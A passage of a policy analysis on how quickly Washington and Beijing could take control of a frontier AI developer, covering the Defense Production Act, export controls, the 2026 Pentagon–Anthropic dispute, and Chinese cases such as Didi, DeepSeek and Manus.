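But the AIG documents also show that the risk of a lawsuit may not deter officials. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote on 17 September 2008 that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", then asked who would challenge it. Officials went ahead anyway. The trial judge later warned that a government rescuing a company from bankruptcy could impose almost any terms "without fear of reprisal", because the owners could never prove a loss.

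Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* called the 2015 judgment the first decisive rebuke by a court of the government's response to the crisis, but predicted that it would have little effect. The appeals court later overturned the judgment. Congress did more to restrain the Federal Reserve in 2010, when it banned emergency loans to single companies.

In these cases, the prospect of review affected how officials acted more than whether they acted. It led them to use trusts, keep careful records and, in Britain, delay. These cases may understate the effect, because they would not include takeovers that officials abandoned on legal advice.

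The threat of court review also depends on what a court could still undo. The steel mills were unchanged after eight weeks, so their owners could resume control. A court in 2015 could not have recovered the money AIG paid to its trading partners in 2008, and a ruling in Baoshang's favour in 2021 would have returned a bank with no staff or business. Officials have much less to fear from a ruling more than a year after a takeover if they can make irreversible changes in the first few weeks.

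## How quickly could Washington take charge of a frontier AI developer?

In June 2026 the US government got an AI developer's two newest products switched off within a few hours. Taking charge of the developer would be much harder. The 2010 US takeover law covers only financial companies, so officials would need the company's agreement or a new Act of Congress, unless they interpreted an older law broadly and defended that interpretation in court.

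### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the government its strongest power over an unwilling company. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the Act's main section in two. Under the first part, the government can move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do routinely, including for software. Under the second, the president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on almost any conditions that help national defense. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows its limits.

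The government could easily justify demanding priority access to an existing AI model, but demanding the same model without the developer's usage rules would be harder to justify. The government would argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ, while the developer would argue that it doesn't sell a model without those rules. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad language on allocation arguably favors the government.

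An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would be the hardest to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the DPA doesn't clearly let the government make a company build one. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones in 2015 and 2016. One judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. However, the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA. Courts also haven't settled whether a developer's choices about how its model behaves count as free speech.

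Officials could issue any of these orders in a day. Because disobedience is a crime, the company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. Its managers would keep their jobs in the meantime. A long series of orders might dictate much of what the company did, but the Act doesn't let officials dismiss the chief executive or vote the shares. The German trustee and the Chinese takeover teams could do both from the first day.

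The DPA is also temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. A stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December extended it again, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. President Trump used the Act on 22 October to expand oil production and refining, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

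The DPA extension probably ends on 11 December, like other extensions in the same law. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably place new orders under existing ones. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the DPA by five years.

The original Act of 1950 went further and let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Truman administration had thought requisitioning too slow, and its lawyers in the steel mills case called the procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

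Two other laws still let the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory military order. One applies only in war or when war is imminent, and the other only to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. These laws are the closest Washington has to a standing power to take over an AI developer. But Congress wrote them with factories and mines in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a trained model is an "article" and whether a rented data center counts as the developer's plant.

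### Laws that restrict, and deals that buy a share

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export. The Commerce Department can require a license for a particular item by sending a single company a letter, without first publishing a general rule. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Officials can therefore act very quickly and are hard to stop, but these controls only let them decide who gets access to a product, not run the company or take its weights.

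The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president could use it to cut a developer off from foreign customers and investors. If the developer already had foreign shareholders, officials might even try to freeze its own assets. But a freeze doesn't transfer ownership. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who took part. Courts may also read the Act narrowly. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed under the Act.

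A supply-chain designation allows officials to exclude a supplier from certain government purchases because its products might be a security risk. The company loses sales but keeps its managers and its other customers.

The government can also buy shares if the company agrees. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. The same year it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants. It could demand that share because the president had the power to block the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. If Trump's suggestion of stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI led to deals like these, the government would gain money or a veto, but the existing managers would stay in charge. A deal on terms as harsh as AIG's would give the government control within days, but only a similarly desperate company would accept it.

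| Tool | What officials can do | Who runs the company |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Put government orders first, require contracts, allocate services | Existing managers, under orders |
| Laws on refused military orders | Take possession of a plant | The government, if courts apply these laws to AI |
| Export-control letter | Bar foreigners from a model | Existing managers |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings that involve foreigners | Existing managers |
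| Supply-chain designation | Exclude the company from government purchases | Existing managers |
| Stake by agreement | Whatever the company accepts | Existing managers, in the Intel and US Steel deals |
| New Act of Congress | Whatever Congress authorizes, within the Constitution | The government, if the Act says so |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a contract dispute in February 2026, the government threatened to use one of these tools and used another. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross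 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled on one of the lawsuits that followed.

The Pentagon argued that the president and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported.

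Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On Tuesday 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to compel it. Both Rozenshtein and the California judge pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies the company is a danger to national security and the second implies it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday.

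At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Several agencies cut off access that day. The formal designation followed on 3 March, a week after the ultimatum.

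In a four-page memo dated 2 March, after the announcement, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government then shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future updates, and said it could no longer trust the company. Yet on 4 March the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

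The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That was 27 days after Hegseth's announcement.

The other statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court refused to suspend the second designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover, but they gave more weight to the risk of forcing the military to keep using "an unwanted vendor" of AI during a war. They also noted that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

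In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute at issue concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott the company, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

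The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court. CCIA argues that the government could now treat ordinary license terms as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

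The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement, because the D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Lin had accepted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case.

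Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had not given up its two restrictions. The government acted within days, but the measure it chose only allowed it to take its own business elsewhere. It may not have wanted to do more than that, and it kept working with Anthropic on other things. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model.

### Eighteen days in June

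On 12 June the government used a stronger tool, the export-control directive that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and began removing everyone's access the same day.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The main account of the government's reasons therefore comes from the company that the government was restricting. There is still a reasonable case for the government's action. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and foreign intelligence services could have used it too. Officials who believed its safeguards had failed could not spend weeks debating the evidence while the model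 stayed online, and they may have had good reasons to keep that evidence out of a letter.

Anthropic replied that the reported bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that outside testers, including the US government, had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that no developer could make a model impossible to misuse. It argued that new releases would almost stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

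Anthropic presumably cut off Americans too because it could not tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Developers with such a check could respond to the same letter by blocking only foreign users.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, before a court had settled whether they were lawful. No other intervention in this comparison took effect as quickly, but that speed depended on Anthropic obeying an order it disagreed with. Its own staff switched the models off, so officials didn't have to enter a building or operate a computer.

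The directive also did not restrict most of Anthropic's research. Foreign employees lost access to the two models, which could seriously slow a company with many foreign researchers, but American staff could keep working. In a rapid takeoff, the greatest danger might come from a model that has no customers to cut off yet but that its developer is using internally to build the next one.

### The price of a solvent company

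The owners of AIG and Northern Rock went without compensation because their companies depended on public loans. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that doesn't need public money. Suppose a developer can pay its debts and investors value it at $500 billion. Its shares would be worth that much without government support, so under the Fifth Amendment the government would owe the owners roughly $500 billion if it took the company.

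A private developer is harder to value than a listed company, where the share price is the obvious measure. The price in the developer's last funding round is a starting point, but a few investors agreed to that price for a small part of the company, often on special terms. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking itself. The government therefore couldn't count on a ban on the developer's products to lower the price it paid for the company a month later, if the owners could show that both steps were part of one plan.

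Temporary control could also be expensive for the government. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building. An AI developer kept out of its market for a few months during a rapid takeoff could lose most of its value. Copying the weights might also be expensive, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

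The government would have arguments for paying less. It usually owes nothing for stopping a dangerous use of property, so it could probably suspend an unsafe model without compensation, as it did in June. That argument is much weaker if officials keep the model and use it themselves. The government could also dispute whether the company was solvent. Frontier developers spend heavily, and one that depended on raising new money every few months might look more like AIG if investors stopped funding it.

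The amount owed to the owners wouldn't necessarily slow a takeover. The Constitution doesn't require payment in advance, and the Treasury has a standing fund for court judgments against the government. But if Congress hadn't authorized the seizure, the owners could ask a court to return the company, as the steelmakers did in 1952.

### How fast could Congress act?

Congress could authorize a takeover, and it has sometimes acted within days or weeks. In 2001 it approved the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September. In 2008 it passed the $700 billion bank rescue in about two weeks, even though the House of Representatives voted down the first version.

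Britain passed its British Steel Act in a day, but the government had a large majority. An American president may face a hostile House, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. On 8 August the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a stopgap law that extended the Defense Production Act, but the House didn't approve it until 1 September, 24 days later, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. That delay isn't a fair guide to a crisis, because there was no emergency and August is normally a recess. But a bill to seize one of the country's most valuable companies would meet far more opposition.

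The main AI bills of late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models rather than take over their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December, compares three of them. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills had become law by 4 December.

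These bills could make a later takeover faster, although they wouldn't themselves let officials run a company. In the financial and industrial cases, governments spent most of their time deciding whether to act. Officials with evaluators inside a developer would learn of a danger sooner and have less reason to rely on the developer's account of it. They could also stop a release under a law written for that purpose, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

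### Should the government own one?

The main argument for nationalization is that advanced AI is too dangerous and too valuable for private companies to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no startup can handle superintelligence, and expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A company may be unable to protect its model weights from foreign spies, and competition gives it a reason to release models before they are safe. A government that owned all the leading developers could end the race between them. The public would also share in the profits, the main attraction of equity stakes.

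Hegseth made a version of this argument that appealed more to democracy in February, when he said "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If AI becomes as important to military power as its developers expect, it's hard to see why a chief executive's judgment should override an elected government's.

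Opponents fear what that government would do with the technology. Anthropic's two restrictions covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of the government's own citizens. If the state had owned the company, officials could have removed both without a public argument or a lawsuit. Lin's finding that the government had punished a critic makes this fear more concrete, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about the same dispute. Elections are also a slow check on a president who gains a decisive advantage in a few months.

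Buying one developer would also leave its competitors free to carry on, and buying all of them could cost more than $1 trillion. Officials would become responsible for testing products they wanted to use, a conflict of interest that would be bad for safety. A power to block models would avoid that conflict and cost far less, but it would do little to protect the weights from theft, and the profits would still go to private shareholders.

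## How quickly could Beijing take charge of a frontier AI developer?

Chinese officials took charge of Anbang and Baoshang under statutes that cover only financial firms. No published Chinese law gives a regulator the same power over an AI developer in peacetime. Officials can still stop a developer from selling itself to foreigners or releasing a model in China, and can stop its founder from going abroad, usually without asking a court. In 2026 they ordered Meta to give up the AI startup Manus, 119 days after Meta bought it.

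### Laws that reach a technology company

Several Chinese security and emergency laws apply to companies of every kind:

| Law | What has to happen first | What officials can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (2007, revised 2024) | A natural disaster, major accident, epidemic or public-security incident | Requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles for temporary use |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | The legislature's Standing Committee orders mobilisation because of a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Requisition facilities, equipment and premises; control whole industries |
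| National Security Law (2015) | A national security need | Require companies to cooperate with security measures; review investments and key technologies |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | A police or state security investigation, or a review of network products | Demand technical help |
| Data Security Law (2021) | An investigation, or data handling that may affect national security | Obtain data; review how a company handles it |

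None of these laws expressly lets officials replace a company's managers or vote its shares. The mobilisation law comes closest, because it lets the government "control" industries including finance, telecommunications and information networks once mobilisation begins. The law doesn't define control, so officials could probably read it as a power to give a developer binding orders or put a team in its offices. They could also requisition its data centres and call up some of its engineers, since the law requires most adults of working age to perform defence service if asked.

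Other countries would take a mobilisation order as a sign that China was preparing for war, and the government has never issued one under the 2010 law. The procedure could still be quick. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months, but in July 2023 its leaders called a session for the following day to replace the foreign minister.

The Emergency Response Law has a much lower threshold, and any government from county level up can use it. In February 2020 the health bureau of Dali, a city in the south-west, requisitioned a shipment of face masks that was on its way to another city. Higher authorities made the bureau return the masks and disciplined the officials responsible. A large cyberattack carried out with an AI model might count as an emergency under this law. It would be harder to classify a model as an emergency if it was improving alarmingly fast but had harmed nobody.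 Officials who requisitioned a developer's servers could stop its work, but they would have no clear right to tell its staff what to do.

The Data Security Law may offer the quickest legal route to a trained model. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which is broad enough to include model weights. Police and state security officers can, with their own superiors' approval, obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate a crime. They could therefore try to demand a copy of the weights while leaving the company's managers in place. There is no known case of this, and a copy would be of little use without enough computing power and people who understood the model.

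### How fast officials entered Didi

The ride-hailing company Didi is a useful example of how these laws work on a technology firm. Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. On 16 July officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, were stationed at the company.

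Officials entered Didi 14 days after the review started, without a bank run or a takeover statute. But they came to inspect the company, much like the teams that arrived at Anbang in June 2017. Didi's founders kept their posts, and the regulator didn't announce its fine of about 8 billion yuan until July 2022. The 14 days also exclude the earlier stage of the dispute, when regulators reportedly urged Didi to postpone its listing.

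Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, followed a similar pattern. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators blocked both companies' plans within days, but Ma did not give up control of Ant until January 2023, about 26 months after the suspension.

### What the Private Economy Promotion Law says about property

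The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect on 20 May 2025. It allows the state to expropriate or requisition a private company's property only in the public interest and within the powers, conditions and procedures set by law, and it requires fair and reasonable compensation. Officials who freeze or seize property during a case must separate the company's assets from its owner's, and illegal gains from lawful property. They may not take more than the case justifies or keep it longer than the law allows.

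These rules respond to a common complaint among Chinese business owners that local police and prosecutors arrest an owner and then strip the business of its assets. They offer much less protection against the central government, which can change the laws that set those powers and procedures. The new law also puts all work on the private economy under the Communist Party's leadership.

A ministry can't give itself the power to take over a company, though, because under China's Legislation Law only the national legislature can authorise the expropriation or requisition of private property. Bills usually go through three readings, but since 2023 the Standing Committee has been able to pass some laws after a single reading in an emergency. Beijing could therefore pass a law for a specific takeover, as London did with British Steel, and would have no opposition party to delay it.

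### Ways to influence a company from inside

Officials can also influence a developer without using a takeover power, most commonly through a Party committee. Party rules call for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. It has no such formal role in a private company, where its secretary may be a manager whose salary depends on the founder. Baoshang's inactive committee shows how little a committee can achieve against a determined owner. At a cooperative company, a committee gives officials information and a way to pass on instructions, but the founder still makes the decisions.

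A *special management share* is a small shareholding, often about 1%, that gives the state a board seat or a veto. In April 2021, state investors, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers. The stake gave them one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

One director can't outvote two, so the share's power depends on which decisions the company's articles of association reserve for that director. The director also sees the board's papers, so officials learn of plans early and can object through other channels. At ByteDance, the director sits on the board of a subsidiary, while the founder's voting power is in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands. A special management share is therefore more useful for blocking decisions than for running a company, and officials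 may not have time to negotiate one in a crisis.

An *exit ban* puts pressure on a person instead. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets a central government department forbid Chinese citizens to leave the country, without a court order, if it thinks they may endanger national security or interests. A banned founder keeps every legal power over the company, but has to negotiate with a government that decides when they can travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such warnings may keep many people at home without a ban. Neither method works on people who have already left, unless they have family or property in China.

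### Control over products, chips and exports

Rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the Chinese public AI services that could shape public opinion. This includes any general chatbot. Officials decide whether and when the product goes on sale, and they influence its answers. But the rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A developer would not need to register an unreleased model that it used to build a better one.

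Officials have more influence over that kind of internal work through computing power. Managers still choose what to train, but officials influence how much computing power they have for it. According to the Cairo Review, the five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for state purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and dispatch computing power. State-owned companies are also expanding their data centres. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told big technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

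If a developer rents its computers from a state-owned company, officials may be able to stop a training run with a phone call. This would be quicker than any of the legal procedures and would not require the founder's consent. Officials would have to know that the run was happening, and stopping it would be harder if the developer owned its data centres.

Beijing can use export controls to limit where a model goes. In August 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models on computers overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks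 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Developers must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the ministry prepares the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the controls take effect, a developer will need the ministry's approval to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but work inside China will be largely unaffected. In this respect the draft is much milder than Washington's June order against Anthropic.

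### A small state stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for its cheap and capable V3 and R1 models. For years it had relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 it turned to outside investors to pay for computing power and better employee benefits.

Liang led DeepSeek's funding round, putting in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Before the deal closed, people had expected a large state fund for the chip industry to lead it. Most of the other investors bought a share of future profits but no votes. They had to keep their stakes for five years and did not expect board seats.

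A different state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, got better terms. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no minimum holding period, according to a report by The Information relayed in 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). This bought 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to company records from 14 July cited in 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The other new investors held 8.52% through a shared vehicle.

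DeepSeek never announced the investment, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, which had to disclose a tiny indirect stake in DeepSeek to its shareholders. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) derives a deal valuation of about 351 billion yuan from Korrun's filing. At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.28%, which matches the records.

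The fund's 0.28% holding is too small to outvote the founder, but it lets the fund attend shareholders' meetings and, while DeepSeek remains a limited liability company, ask for the company's accounts. The special terms suggest that the fund wanted some standing inside the company and that DeepSeek had reason to grant it. There is no public evidence that the fund has a board seat or veto, so the holding does not appear to be a special management share like the one at ByteDance.

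DeepSeek took more state money in a second funding round that autumn. It raised about 105.5 billion yuan, and its valuation rose to 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investors hold their 17.3% of DeepSeek through another vehicle. The state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom contributed about 7.7% and 2.9% of that vehicle's money, which gives them a combined indirect share of roughly 1.8% of DeepSeek. An investment company linked to the state insurer China Life also took part.

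These investors don't control the vehicle's votes. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports, based on company records, that Liang owns 99% of the vehicle's managing partner. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. People close to the deal told 杨 that DeepSeek screened its investors, left almost no room for negotiation, and gave them little information about itself.

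Liang's strong position is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing already runs China's AI developers. In 2026 investors were competing to invest in DeepSeek, and state-owned companies accepted Liang's terms just as the others did. The state may also have seen no need to insist on voting rights, because it can use its regulatory powers whoever owns the shares. For example, DeepSeek has been preparing to list in Shanghai, which requires official approval.

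State funds have invested in other developers too. In July 2026 a fund linked to the national social security fund became a shareholder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, according to Bianews, a Chinese technology news service. The available records show who holds the shares but not how much say the funds have in running the company.

### Manus: a completed sale undone

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its founders started the business in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 they moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed the Chinese operations. The American company Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion.

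| Date | What happened | Days since the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus | 0 |
| January 2026 | Chinese authorities begin a review | Up to 33 |
| March 2026 | Authorities reportedly bar the founders from leaving China | 62–92 |
| 27 April 2026 | Planning agency orders the deal unwound | 119 |
| By 11 June 2026 | Meta cuts Manus off from its data systems | 164 |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users it is returning to independence | 225 |
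| By 3 September 2026 | Manus is operating independently | 248 |

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued the order in a single sentence and gave no reasons. Because the order came from the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, infers that it rested on China's 2021 rules for checking whether such investments threaten national security. It was the first time China had used those rules to undo a completed deal.

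O'Melveny also explains why officials chose this route. They had looked at export controls and rules on sending data abroad, but neither could change who owned the company. Competition law could have, but the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons. The investment rules let the NDRC call in an unreported deal and prohibit it outright.

The investment rules normally apply when foreigners invest in China, and Manus had already left the country. The NDRC avoided this difficulty by referring in its order to Meta's purchase of the Manus "project" instead of naming a company. O'Melveny interprets this as a signal that the NDRC still claims authority over a business with Chinese technology and founders, wherever it is registered.

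The founders' presence in China gave officials more direct leverage over the deal. If the founders could not leave, they had a strong personal reason to help undo the sale, however a court in Singapore or California might have ruled on the order. Meta also had reason to comply, since it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad.

Meta carried out the order. By June it had blocked data flows between the two businesses and told its staff to phase out Manus, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since the purchase on 29 December, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported. By early September the original founders were running Manus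 as an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

Meta and the founders could not appeal in China because the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes decisions in these security reviews final. This rules out both lawsuits and complaints to a higher authority. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge its supply-chain designation in two American courts.

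The Manus case is strong evidence of Beijing's reach, because Beijing undid a completed purchase of a business based in another country by Meta, one of the world's largest companies. It is weaker evidence of speed, since the order took about four months and carrying it out took another four. Officials could perhaps have moved faster in an emergency, but they already had an obvious reason to hurry, because Meta was absorbing the company during the review. Meta's engineers also had months to learn how Manus worked, and deleting users' data could not remove that knowledge.

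The order removed Manus's foreign owner and returned the business to its founders, so it did not put officials in charge either. Manus also built its agents largely on other companies' models, so the case doesn't show how officials would handle a developer with valuable weights of its own.

Beijing can act much faster when it only has to forbid something. It banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant four days after the Dutch government's order against the company.

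### Would Beijing steer before it seized?

According to the Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay, Beijing would not nationalise its AI developers overnight. It has so many other ways to influence them that it has less need than Washington to seize one. Officials would first tighten licensing, demand access to models, ration computing power and give companies direct instructions. They might also push developers into partnerships with state companies or national laboratories. Beijing would formally nationalise a developer only if these methods failed, or if one company became both essential and unmanageable.

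The main reason the essay gives is that a takeover could ruin what the state wanted to control. Leading developers depend on top engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere and freedom to experiment. If officials took over and the best people left, the company could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Beijing's policy documents stress pay, recruitment and support for private firms, which suggests officials understand this risk.

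The events of 2026 mostly fit this argument. The state took a small stake in DeepSeek and left Liang in charge. It undid the sale of Manus and gave the business back to its founders. But these events took place in fairly normal times, and the essay itself lists five conditions that could lead to harsher measures:

- One developer or model becomes indispensable, and the company resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
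- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Developers escape official control over computing power by using foreign data centres or foreign capital.

A rapid takeoff in the United States could easily meet the fourth condition. A takeoff at a Chinese developer might meet the first within weeks, because that developer would suddenly matter more than any other company in the country. According to the essay, steering would probably come first even then. That is plausible if officials have months to escalate, but in a takeoff they might not.

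The argument about talent is also weaker in a takeoff. Officials who take over a company in normal times have to worry about whether its engineers will still want to work there in two years. In an emergency that may last a few weeks, keeping them at work might be enough, and exit bans would help. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, the company would need fewer willing engineers. It would still need the few who understood how to run those systems, and they could do a lot of damage by working slowly or making deliberate mistakes.

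Officials might also know less about a developer than outsiders assume. According to the Cairo Review, American AI developers are deeply involved with their country's military industry, but there is no evidence that Chinese developers are. A team sent into a Chinese developer might therefore include few people who had worked with its most advanced systems. Even the experienced regulators at Anbang and Baoshang needed many months to understand the companies' accounts.

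The strongest precedent for direct control is the working group at HNA, which the company invited in when it was short of cash. A successful AI developer would be under less financial pressure, but its founder would face many other kinds of pressure, including the threat of arrest. Beijing could probably have a working group inside DeepSeek within a day if Liang agreed.

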